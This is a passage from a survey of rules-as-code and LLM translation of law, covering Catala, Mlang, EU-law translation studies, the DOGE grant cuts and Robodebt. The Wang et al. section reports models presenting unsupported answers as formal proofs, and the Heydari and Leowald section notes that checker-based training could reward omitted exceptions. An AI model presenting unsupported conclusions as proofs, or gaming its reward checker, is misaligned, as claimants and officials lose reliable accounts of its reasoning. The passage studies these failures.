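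The language can also detect a missing rule. Suppose the legislature had written the 20 per cent rule only for incomes above $10,000 and later repealed the low-income rate. No rule would then set a rate for a household with one child and an income of $8,000, so the program would stop with an error.

This protection does not extend to yes-or-no conditions, which Catala treats as false unless some rule makes them true. If a drafter forgets a group of claimants when defining who is eligible for a benefit, the program finds them ineligible without reporting a gap. Merigoux and colleagues chose this default because they believe the law works that way. It often does, but the default also makes some drafting mistakes look like ordinary refusals.

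### What the proof covers

Catala's compiler translates Catala into ordinary code in stages. The most delicate stage replaces default logic, which mainstream languages lack, with the mechanism those languages normally use to signal and catch errors. Merigoux and colleagues used F*, a proof assistant, to prove that if a definition evaluates to some value before this stage, the translated program evaluates to the same value. They also proved that the translation preserves types, so a yes-or-no condition cannot become a number.

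The proof took about 3,500 lines and a month of one person's work. It was worth the effort, because while writing it the team discovered that the simpler theorem they first had in mind was false.

The proof does not cover every feature of the language. The compiler also runs a separate version of the proved translation, about 100 lines long, which the team compared with the original by reading the two side by side. Parcoursup had a similar gap between the proved WhyML and the Java on the platform. The other stages of the compiler have no such proof, and errors occur there. Goutagny and colleagues found that Catala programs translated into Python sometimes rounded numbers slightly differently from the reference version, and supplied a fix. OCaml's *package catala*, the software's official description, refers to a "partial certification" and describes the compiler as "yet unstable".

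The F* proof does not show that a Catala program means what the statute means. Lawyers have to check that by reading the code, and Catala's designers tested whether they could. The designers gave 18 law students in Paris, none of whom had programmed before, the first paragraph of Section 121 and its Catala version, in which they had planted a bug by reversing a comparison sign. The students had ten minutes to read the code and, later, fifteen minutes for questions. By the end, seven students were willing to certify that the code matched the law, including two who had spotted the bug.

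Merigoux and colleagues found this result very encouraging after such a short introduction, though it also means that five of the seven students were ready to certify a faulty program. Lawyers who know the statute might do better than French students reading American tax law, but the study gives little support for relying on a lawyer's approval alone.

### Errors in family and housing benefits

The team's first complete French example was the family benefits calculation, which draws on 27 articles of the social security code and takes about 1,500 lines, including the legal text. They compared its results with those of the official online simulator and found no differences. The simulator had no option for a child in the care of social services, so they examined its public source code and found that it wrongly applied the income limit to families with one child in the overseas territories.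 The simulator's maintainers corrected the error after the team reported it.

Comparing outputs had missed the error, presumably because none of the test families triggered it. CUTECat, the tool that Goutagny and colleagues built, addresses this weakness by generating the test families itself. It runs the program on one household and records every condition that affected the result. It then reverses the last condition and uses a solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of conditions, to find a household that fits the changed set. It repeats this until it has explored every path it can find.

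CUTECat needs four households to test the simplified income tax. The first has no income and no children, so the 10 per cent rate applies. The second has no income and three children, which produces the conflict. The other two each earn $10,000.01; the one with two children owes $2,000, and the one with three owes $1,500.

The researchers also ran CUTECat on the rental part of France's housing benefits, where it produced 186,390 test households in under seven hours. The full housing benefits program is the largest in Catala, at nearly 20,000 lines including the legal text. In a separate trial, CUTECat found all 20 errors the researchers had planted, taking about half a second each on average.

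But lawyers would still have to check each answer against the statute, and 186,390 answers are too many to check. The tool simplifies calculations by hand by choosing round sums of money where it can. Some of the households were also impossible, such as those overseas in housing zone 3, since as far as the researchers know all overseas territories are in zone 2. Lawyers could help rule these out in advance.

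CUTECat found one real conflict in the housing benefits. One rule covers tenants who share a flat and another covers tenants who rent a single bedroom, and both apply to someone who shares a rented bedroom. Merigoux had already found this case by hand and asked the relevant administrations about it. They thought it unlikely to arise and gave no interpretation.

Critics of rules as code worry about who has the authority to interpret the law in such cases. If the agency will not do it, a programmer under pressure to deliver working software may choose a reading. That reading then applies to every such tenant until one of them takes the agency to court, which most people never do. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software applied an unlawful method for years before anyone stopped it.

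Catala's designers answer that the program should stop when it has no authorised reading of the law, and that lawyers should supply one. This is safer than guessing, but the tenant still needs a decision, so an agency using Catala would need an official to handle the cases where the program stops.

### Ambiguous dates

*Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) describes how adding months or years to a date can produce a day that does not exist. For example, adding two years to 29 February 2004 gives 29 February 2006. Java's standard date library changes this to 28 February, while a common Unix tool changes it to 1 March. Catala's own first date library gave even odder results, such as 3 March for one month after 31 January in non-leap years.

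Laws deal with this inconsistently. France's civil procedure code rounds deadlines down, but other branches of law may round up or have no rule. European Community acts have treated a month as 30 days, while India's Supreme Court held that a month's length varies for customs purposes.

A one-day difference in how software rounds a date can change a benefit calculation for a whole month. One housing benefit rule depends on whether the current date falls before the first day of the month in which a child turns two. A child born on 29 February 2024 turns two on either 28 February or 1 March 2026, depending on the rounding, so the cut-off is either 1 February or 1 March.

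Monat and colleagues wrote a new date library and used F* to prove facts about the arithmetic behind it. They showed, for example, that adding the same period to a later date never gives an earlier result. They also found that some seemingly obvious properties are false. If the software rounds down, adding one month to 31 March and then another gives 30 May, but adding two months at once gives 31 May. A programmer who simplifies the code could therefore change someone's entitlement by accident.

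With the new library, Catala stops whenever a date needs rounding, unless the programmer has specified which way to round, ideally citing a legal reference. An automatic analysis of the housing benefits program found two ambiguous calculations, and a partly manual check found 16 more. Ten of those 16 could only affect dates before 2023.

Monat and colleagues argue that choosing a rounding direction arbitrarily amounts to interpreting the law, and that a citizen who loses by the choice could challenge it in court. Yet they had to choose one themselves for age checks in the housing benefits, and they rounded up while they tried to reach the responsible agencies. They would prefer to calculate both ways and give claimants the better result, in keeping with a general principle of French social security law. That seems fair, but it is also a rule that the agencies would have to adopt.

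Relying on an official source does not always protect someone if the source is wrong. Monat and colleagues cite the US Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bowles v. Russell*. A lower court had given Bowles 17 days to file an appeal when the rules allowed only 14. He relied on the longer deadline and lost the appeal because it was late. Similarly, a family that trusts an official benefits simulator could have to repay the difference if the simulator is wrong, because the statute would prevail over the code.

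### Questions about the whole tax

Once a tax is written as a formal program, researchers can analyze how it applies to every possible taxpayer at once. In *Étude formelle de l’implémentation du code des impôts*, Merigoux, Monat and Gaie gave M an exact mathematical meaning and tested their version against data from the DGFiP. They then built a prototype that uses a solver to infer general properties of French income tax.

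For the simplified tax described earlier, one such property might be that nobody ends up poorer by earning more. The tax violates this property, because a childless household with $10,000 pays 10 per cent and keeps $9,000, while one with a cent more pays 20 per cent and keeps about $8,000. Catala reports no error because exactly one rate applies to each household. A solver can find the problem if someone specifies the property to check.

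The three researchers suggest that such results could add to economists' studies of how taxes redistribute income. Those studies often simulate a sample of households and may miss rare combinations that a solver would find. But the solver's answers describe the M program, so they will not match the law if the program misapplies the tax code.

### What French agencies run

French income tax still depends on rules written in M, and the main change has been to the compiler. Merigoux and other researchers reconstructed the DGFiP's system and wrote Mlang, an open-source compiler meant to replace it. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* reported that the DGFiP was "officially transitioning" to Mlang for production. In January 2026 the owners of the researchers' public repository closed it to further changes. The *Mlang* entry on code.gouv.fr, the government's catalogue of public code, shows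 a copy under the DGFiP's own account from about the same time. This looks like a handover to the tax administration, but it does not prove that Mlang calculates actual tax bills.

Mlang has passed all of the DGFiP's private tests for incomes from 2018 to 2021. According to the project's own description, MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler*, passing the public, randomly generated tests means that Mlang reproduces the DGFiP's calculation, but not that the calculation follows the law.

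The published M rules are hard for citizens to read and may be out of date. One DGFiP repository of income tax rules, listed in code.gouv.fr's *calculette-ir*, had received no new code for almost two years by spring 2026. Catala's designers hope citizens will be able to check the law's calculations themselves. For most people, using the web simulator that runs on the family benefits program is probably a more realistic way to do this than reading the code.

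Catala is at an earlier stage. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) reports two proofs of concept, one with the DGFiP and one with CNAF, the family benefits agency. The DGFiP also hosts an income tax project in Catala. The project's task labels distinguish questions that need legal interpretation from readings that the DGFiP has validated. This is a sensible response to the worry about authority because it records that the administration, rather than a programmer, approved a reading, though a court could still disagree.

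The work needed to adopt Catala is hard to estimate. In 2021, four two-hour sessions were enough to formalise about 15 per cent of Section 121, which one of the team's lawyers considered among the hardest sections of the US tax code. On that basis, Merigoux and colleagues thought a small team could formalise the whole tax code in a few years, but that estimate covers only the first version. According to a talk at ECOOP (2026), a programming languages conference, such programs may need changes every year, remain in use for decades, and need both lawyers and computer scientists to get them right. An agency would therefore have to keep both kinds of staff available long after finishing the first version. Language models might reduce the work, since approaches like Catala still rely largely on people to write the code, as *Law And Order* (2026) notes.

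Recent work has added little on whether lawyers can read Catala, so the study with 18 students remains the main evidence. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reviewed how researchers had tested the correctness of Mlang, Catala and similar systems. It found that they had mostly compared the systems with the administration's own code, another calculator or other encodings of the same rules, and that none had checked the rules against independent records of real outcomes as the law changed. Mlang's tests came from the DGFiP's own lawyers, and the family benefits program's results were compared with a state-sponsored simulator. If the administration has misread the law, a program that repeats the mistake can pass both kinds of test.

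## Language models translating and applying legal rules

*Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) notes that translating one section of tax law into Catala takes hours, and that the French tax code has about 3,500 pages. Language models can draft a translation much faster. But a law can have more than one reasonable reading, as the EU's driving-time rule does, so two competent translators may write different specifications.

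### Comparing translations by their decisions

Two programs can look different and always give the same answer, or look almost identical and disagree. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, therefore compare translations by the cases they decide differently. They illustrate the method with an invented rule. An organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. It must delete the data if:

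- (a) the retention period has expired;
- (b) the person has asked for erasure.

The rule has no "and" or "or" between (a) and (b), so the translator has to supply one. Write b for a legal basis, p for an expired period and e for an erasure request. The two readings are:

keep the data = b and not (p or e)

keep the data = b and not (p and e)

If there is a legal basis, they give these results:

| Period expired | Erasure requested | "Or" version | "And" version |
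|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | keep | keep |
| yes | no | delete | keep |
| no | yes | delete | keep |
| yes | yes | delete | delete |

A solver finds the two middle rows by searching for facts on which the formulas disagree. It then drops any fact that doesn't affect the disagreement, so that each result is as general as possible. A language model turns the result into a short story with a question that a lawyer can answer without reading any code. For example, a hospital holds a patient's records on a statutory basis, the retention period ended last month, and the patient has not asked for erasure. May the hospital keep the records?

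In practice, two translations of a legal rule rarely use the same concepts. One may treat an erasure request as a single yes-or-no fact, while another lists the channels through which a request can arrive. A language model first has to match the concepts in the two versions. The solver then compares the versions using the most detailed concepts they share and ignores any finer detail. Vernie and Grabmair used Claude Opus 4.6 for the matching because it gave the most consistent results over repeated runs. They had no reference answers for checking its matches, and they expected two lawyers to disagree about some of them.

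### Nine models and ten EU provisions

Vernie and Grabmair had nine models translate ten provisions of EU law, on subjects such as data protection, unfair contract terms and state aid. Each translation answers one yes-or-no question, for example whether the law prohibits an AI practice. The 90 translations make 360 pairs in which both translate the same provision. They set aside 56 pairs that had too few concepts in common for a useful comparison. Of the other 304, roughly half agreed on every case the solver could compare, and the rest disagreed on at least one.

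Some pairs of translations disagreed on a single pattern of facts, and one pair disagreed on 58,283. The share of concepts that two translations had in common barely predicted this number, with a rank correlation of 0.09. Even among the quarter of pairs with the most concepts in common, only 42 per cent always agreed. A reviewer therefore can't tell from two translations having the same structure whether they would decide cases alike.

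Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations disagreed with the other models' in 71 per cent of comparisons, and Qwen 3.5's did in 32 per cent. A model that disagrees with all the others may be right, so these figures do not measure the models' quality.

The most striking split concerns Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits systems that categorise individuals by biometric data to infer their race, among other traits. The prohibition does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". In the test case, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from facial geometry but does not label or filter lawfully acquired datasets. Four models' translations prohibit the system and four allow it. The ninth model's translation omits the disputed point.

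In the four permissive translations, law enforcement is a separate exception. The other four also require the police to have acquired the data lawfully. Lawyers also disagree about this clause. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, while civil society groups argue that the wording supports a narrower reading. An agency that asked only one model would have received a definite answer, with no sign that the clause's meaning was disputed.

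Other disagreements came from mistakes. The EU's directive on unfair contract terms applies to terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. In one test case, a gym manager improvises a clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries to €500. The new member has no chance to change it, and the manager cannot prove that they negotiated it. Kimi K2.5's translation covered a term only if the business had drafted it in advance and failed to prove negotiation, so it did not cover this clause. In the translations by Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1, either condition was enough, and Vernie and Grabmair consider this reading correct.

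The comparison did not reveal a second mistake about the same provision, because both models made it. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5 required a term to be drafted in advance to count as not negotiated, although the directive gives this only as one way for a term to qualify. As with Parcoursup's two implementations, agreement between the models does not rule out a shared mistake.

The study probably overstates how far well-prepared translators would diverge. The models received only the text of each article, without the related articles, official guidance and case law that a lawyer would consult. They were also told to build the test a legal expert would apply rather than merely reword the statute, which left more room for interpretation. Still, the extra sources would not have settled the Article 5 case, because critics dispute the official guidance on it.

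People also disagree about much shorter texts. In *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), two annotators judged whether statements followed from clauses in confidentiality agreements. They agreed on 81 per cent of the examples, and a logician settled the rest. Most disagreements were about whether a clause supported a statement by itself or only with an unstated assumption.

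### Comparing drafts with expert code

Lorenzo and colleagues compared models' translations with Catala code that lawyers and programmers had written for French taxes and benefits. They collected 591 provisions and held back 89 for testing. For each one, the model received the legal text and the Catala definitions of the concepts involved.

Catala is so rare that GPT-4.1 had probably seen none of it in training. Without examples, 2 per cent of its answers were valid Catala; with 16 examples in the prompt, 89 per cent were. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a smaller model that the researchers trained on part of the collection, reached 93 per cent.

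Valid code only has to follow the grammar of the language. The other scores measured how closely the answers resembled the experts' code, which can lower the score of a correct answer or raise that of a wrong one. One answer lost marks for giving a rule's last day as 30 April where the experts had written "before 1 May", although the meaning was the same. Another was nearly identical to the experts' text but would apply a housing benefit rule until the end of December 2023, three months too long.

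Models often invented such end dates because the provision did not contain them. A better model might leave the date blank, but it would need another source to find the right one. One answer also omitted an exception that the French text introduced with "sauf" (except).

The researchers did not run the generated code on test cases, so the study does not show how often the code would pay someone the wrong amount. They think the code could serve as a first draft for a lawyer and a programmer, but say it often falls far short of what a national tax system needs.

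One way to catch errors is to translate the same text several times and use a solver to check that the versions are equivalent. Heydari and Leowald cite work outside law by Samuel Bayless and colleagues in which this method reached 99 per cent soundness, meaning that it almost never approved an invalid conclusion. For the EU provisions, this check would have flagged the disagreement over Article 5, but not the mistake that GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5 shared. Repeated translations from a single model are even more likely to share mistakes.

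### Applying rules directly

An agency could also skip the translation and give a model the statute and the facts of each case. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested this in *Confidently Wrong* on rules with several layers of exceptions. They work for Aethis, which makes a rule engine, so they have an interest in the result.

One of their tests uses an invented law on spacecraft crews. Crew members need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt in every case. A person therefore passes if:

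(500 hours and a licence) or (aged 60 or over and not orbital) or (1,000 hours)

Take a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence. The first two conditions fail but the third holds, so this person passes. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the wrong answer in all three runs, apparently because they treated the exemption for experience as if it depended on age. GPT-5.4 was right every time. The scores on all 68 spacecraft cases were:

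| Model | Correct in March 2026 | Correct in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 | not retested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not tested | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 60 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 | not retested |

The March errors were all rejections of people who qualified. When Simpson and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to consider each exemption separately, wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now wrongly approved 20 people.

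By April the strongest models made almost no errors on these cases. Claude Opus 4.6 had improved without an announcement or a change of name, and Simpson and colleagues see this as the main problem for a regulated service. An agency that had tested the model in March would unknowingly have been using a different one in April, and the next unannounced change could make the results worse. An agency could avoid this by running a model on its own computers, where nobody else can update it.

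The company's engine scored 100 per cent throughout, but in the main test the answer key consisted of the same encoded rules the engine ran, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. A better test used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks with its own answers. There the engine was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models, by up to 41 percentage points on some tasks, though part of its lead over GPT-5.4 came from that model's sensitivity to prompt format. On 20 especially hard insurance cases, GPT-5.4 matched the engine's perfect score when the researchers set it to reason briefly before answering.

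Wang and colleagues tested a mixture of the two approaches. Five models translated clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic. Each model then used the formulas to classify a statement as following from the clause, contradicting it or doing neither, and a solver separately classified the statement from the same formulas. The solver classifies a statement as following from the clause if the clause cannot be true while the statement is false, and as contradicting it if the two cannot both be true.

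This standard is stricter than ordinary legal reading. One clause allows a recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. Many readers would conclude that the recipient may not use it for purposes outside the agreement. Logically this does not follow, because the clause does not establish that the agreement records the purpose. When the researchers relabelled 400 examples by this standard, they moved 71 from "follows" to "neither". The percentages of correct answers on the final set were:

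| Model | Model reading the text | Model judging the formulas | Solver judging the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

Always answering "neither" would have scored 48 per cent, more than the solver scored with formulas from DeepSeek or Llama. The solver's logic is reliable, so the errors came from the translations, which left out necessary assumptions or contained incorrect code.

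The solver may still be needed, even though all five models scored higher than it did on the same formulas. Wang and colleagues found that every model sometimes gave an answer that the formulas did not support and presented it as the result of formal reasoning. In a benefits office, such an answer could be harder to challenge than an ordinary mistake, because the file would contain what looked like a proof.

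### Checking a decision with a solver

When a Californian county refuses or ends food assistance, it has to send the household a notice that explains why. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system that checks these explanations against the regulations of the state's programme, CalFresh. It works in three steps:

1. A language model translates each regulation into a formula and stores it with its section number.
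2. The model translates the county's explanation into the same vocabulary, and the system adds the facts of the case.
3. A solver checks whether the rules, the facts and the decision can all be true together. If they cannot, it returns a small set of rules that conflict with the decision.

In one case, San Diego County ended the benefits of a person living alone because their income was too high. The relevant formula was:

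if gross income > limit for the household's size, then not eligible

The person had $728.11 in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41. This was above the $2,082 limit, so the solver found no conflict with the decision that the person was ineligible. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible", the solver found a contradiction and identified the correct section.

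They repeated this with 50 cases from the state's public record of appeals, testing each with the real decision and with its opposite. The system judged about 98 per cent correctly. It was less reliable at identifying the provisions involved. On a scale where 1 means no missing or extra provisions, its scores ranged from 0.51 for income cases to 0.83 for citizenship cases.

Reversing the whole decision produces an unusually obvious error. Real mistakes are often subtler, and the test doesn't show how many of those the system would catch.

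A pass is also weak evidence, because it only means that the solver found no contradiction. Suppose the person's income had been $1,500 and the county had ended the benefits anyway. The formula applies only to people above the limit, so it does not contradict the decision. The solver would find a contradiction only if the encoding also included the county's claim that the income was too high, or a rule about who must receive benefits.

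Running the solver a second time with the opposite decision gives a stronger check:

| Income | Decision | Conflict with the decision? | Conflict with its opposite? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,678.41 | benefits ended | no | yes | the decision follows from the rule |
| $2,678.41 | benefits approved | yes | no | the decision breaks the rule |
| $1,500 | benefits ended | no | no | the rule does not justify the decision |

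Some errors pass even this check. The solver would accept a wrong total if the record included someone else's wages, and it would approve a wrongful refusal if the translation left out an exemption that protected the person. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla also used the same model, OpenAI's o1, to translate both the regulations and the explanations. If o1 misread a term the same way both times, the two translations would still agree.

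A failed check shows a fault in the explanation, but the decision itself may still be right. Even so, a claimant who learns which section conflicts with the notice can raise that specific conflict on appeal.

### Training models with formal checks

Heydari and Leowald propose using such checks to train the models that translate laws. They would use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earn high rewards. For each provision, the model would write several translations into an extended form of Catala. A translation would earn the full reward if it was well formed and passed a set of tests, a partial reward if it was well formed but failed some of them, and no reward otherwise. Training would favour the translations that scored above the average for their provision.

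The idea comes from mathematics, where systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from a proof assistant's checks. Heydari and Leowald argue that a model cannot cheat such a checker, because the checker rewards only what it can certify.

The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a model proving a theorem is usually given an exact statement, whereas a model translating law has to write that statement itself. The checker cannot verify that the statement matches the law. A translation that omitted an exception none of the tests covered would still get the maximum score, and training would make the model more likely to repeat the omission.

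Heydari and Leowald propose reducing this risk by taking tests from legal commentaries, translating the code back into ordinary language to compare it with the statute, and sending difficult cases to experts. They accept that a gap between the law and its translation would remain, and they have not yet tested their proposal against other systems.

### The cancelled humanities grants

In early April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants, worth over $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had used ChatGPT to help select them. They gave it grant descriptions and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that they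 did not define DEI and asked for a yes or no with an explanation, in under 120 characters.

This question was the closest thing the project had to a specification. The words "at all" meant that the slightest connection was enough, and ChatGPT had to supply its own definition of the main term. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that ChatGPT flagged a grant to a whaling museum that wanted to offer visitors an "inclusive" experience. ChatGPT also flagged a study of the plastics industry's influence on local policy, giving only "#DEI" as its analysis.

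The statute that created the Endowment has very different criteria. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) quotes the statute's instruction to support work that reflects the "diversity and richness" of American culture, including that of minority and tribal communities. A grant could therefore be flagged for supporting work that Congress had asked the Endowment to fund. The statute also requires the chair to get advice from a council of private citizens before deciding on most applications. In practice, panels of experts review the applications first.

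Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled against the government on 7 May 2026. She found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by penalising viewpoints and also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. DOGE had no legal authority to make them in any case.

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument in a passage that Ascher quotes. She reasoned that DOGE had defined "the operative viewpoint-based criterion" by choosing the tool and writing the prompt. DOGE had then used ChatGPT's answers to justify one cancellation after another, which made the classifications "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) quotes another passage, in which she called ChatGPT the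 government's "chosen instrument".

McMahon thus treated the prompt as a rule that officials had written and were responsible for. On that reasoning, the cancellations would still have been unlawful if DOGE had defined DEI precisely and a verified program had applied the definition without error, because DOGE would still have penalised viewpoints and lacked the authority to cancel grants.

Greater transparency might not have prevented the cancellations either, because the prompt was a single line of plain English that any government lawyer could have read beforehand. Ascher points out that this plainness did help the grant holders in court, because the exchanges with ChatGPT openly recorded the discriminatory reasons, and such direct evidence is rare. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately.

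## Robodebt and Australia's later assessment tools

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated system, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people it believed it had overpaid. As The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains, the system compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income on their tax returns. If the figures didn't match and the person could not supply payslips or other evidence, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year and used that average to calculate a debt. The software worked as its designers intended, but the law required a different calculation.

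### Averaging a year's income

Australian law tests income for most working-age benefits fortnight by fortnight. Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, ignores the first A$150 of income and falls by 60 cents for each dollar above that. The real tests had more steps but worked in a similar way. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. The job then ends, and the person claims the benefit for the next 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income.

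| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual income | A$0 | A$600 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | A$90 | A$90 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | A$510 |

The person was entitled to every dollar, but averaging produces a debt of 13 × A$510, or A$6,630. Even if the agency credited the A$90 a fortnight due under averaging for the first half of the year, the debt would still be A$5,460.

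Write B(y) for the benefit due on a fortnight's income y, yₜ for the income in fortnight t, and Y for the year's income. Adding up over the fortnights in which the person received the benefit:

debt under the law = sum of (amount paid − B(yₜ))

debt under Robodebt = sum of (amount paid − B(Y/26))

The two formulas give the same result for anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written for The Conversation by the researcher who studied averaging for the later public inquiry, points out that many people on benefits don't have such steady earnings. Averaging is especially likely to misstate students' fortnightly earnings, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

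An annual income of A$26,000 could come from a steady job or from six months of work, and no formula can recover the fortnightly amounts from the total alone, so better programming could not have fixed the averaging. A mismatch with the tax records was a good reason to ask questions, but not proof that anyone owed money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023, concluded that averaging as the scheme used it was inaccurate and did not comply with the rules for calculating income.

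### Debts, court cases and compensation

The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It collected over A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reports. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

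The government took Deanna Amato's tax refund to pay an alleged debt, and she challenged the debt in the Federal Court. The government conceded in November 2019, before a trial. The court declared that the averaged figures could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the money.

A class action followed, and in 2020 the government agreed to a settlement that news reports valued at A$1.2 billion. Only A$112 million of that was compensation, and the rest was refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval, to settle an appeal that relied on evidence from the Royal Commission.

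The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution*, 2023). A sealed chapter of her report referred several people for possible civil or criminal proceedings. According to SBS, Holmes thought a compensation scheme would be too complex to set up and recommended higher welfare payments instead.

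### Which checks would have caught it

Proving that Robodebt's code met its specification would not have helped. If the specification had been "calculate the debt from averaged income", a program that did this could have been proved correct. The scheme failed at validation because the specification was unlawful.

Comparing the averaging formula with the statute would have exposed the problem immediately. A welfare lawyer could have found by hand a case where the two give different results, such as the person who worked for half the year. If someone had written the statute's fortnightly test as a second formula, a solver like the one Vernie and Grabmair used on EU law would also have returned such a case.

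In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. A private law firm reached a similar view in 2018, but the department left that advice in draft. Holmes found it "remarkable how little interest there seems to have been" in making sure the scheme was legal.

Tribunals had also rejected averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite numerous decisions against it at the first level of the appeals tribunal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not appeal them. Each ruling could therefore correct one person's debt while the software kept applying the same rule to everyone else.

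So the most useful safeguard would have been a duty to act on legal advice, or at least to publish it. Holmes recommended something close to publication. According to iTnews' *Gov to make automated decision-making transparent*, she wanted agencies to explain automated processes in plain language and to let independent experts examine their business rules and algorithms. Many welfare lawyers would have recognised the flaw in averaging from a one-sentence explanation.

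A specification that matches the law can stop matching it when the law changes, even though a proof that the program meets the specification remains valid. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations, agencies cancelled people's payments automatically. Parliament then amended the law to give officials discretion over whether to cancel, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under target compliance framework* reports that the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found these cancellations unlawful.

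### Two paydays in one month

A British case shows that software can follow the written rules exactly and still produce unlawful results. The government calculates Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, from the earnings a person receives in each monthly assessment period. Danielle Johnson, a single mother, was paid close to the end of her assessment period. When a weekend or bank holiday made her payday earlier, two months' wages fell in one period and none in the next.

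This cost her money because working parents can earn a certain amount each month before their benefit falls. At 2018 rates, a parent who also received help with rent kept the first £198 and lost 63 pence of benefit for each pound above it. With wages of £800 a month, the deductions over two months would be:

one payday in each period: 2 × 0.63 × (£800 − £198) = £758.52

both paydays in the first period: 0.63 × (£1,600 − £198) = £883.26

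The second parent has the same job and wages but loses an extra £124.74, because the allowance for the empty month goes unused. This could happen several times a year.

The High Court ruled in 2019 that the government had misread its own regulation. In *Johnson* (2020), the Court of Appeal accepted the government's reading, but Johnson still won because the court held that it was irrational for the minister not to have made an exception for such a predictable and arbitrary problem. The government had objected that exceptions would be costly and would conflict with the automated design of the benefit. Later that year, the government changed the regulations so that officials could move one of the paydays to another period.

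Comparing Robodebt with the statute would have revealed the error. The Universal Credit software matched its regulation, so finding the problem there required examining how the rule affected a person paid just before a weekend and asking whether any reasonable minister would have left it that way.

### An aged care score that assessors cannot change

A person's income in a given fortnight is a fact, even if an agency lacks the records to establish it, but how much help an 85-year-old needs at home is partly a matter of judgement. Since November 2025, Australia has used software called the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide this for its Support at Home programme. An assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers. Two algorithms then set the person's level of funding and priority in the queue (Social Mag, *Aide à domicile*, 2026), and the assessor can't change either result.

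Earlier guidance had allowed assessors to override the tool's results. In May 2025, they could still accept or adjust the results using buttons in the software, according to HelloCare (2025). But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove the override.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing defends the tool partly on legal grounds. In an internal note published in its *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), staff explain that officials must classify people by the criteria and methods that the aged care rules prescribe. The department also insists that the tool is rule-based and not artificial intelligence. Aged care minister Sam Rae told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", according to HelloCare's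 *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026). This is accurate in the limited sense that assessors supply the information.

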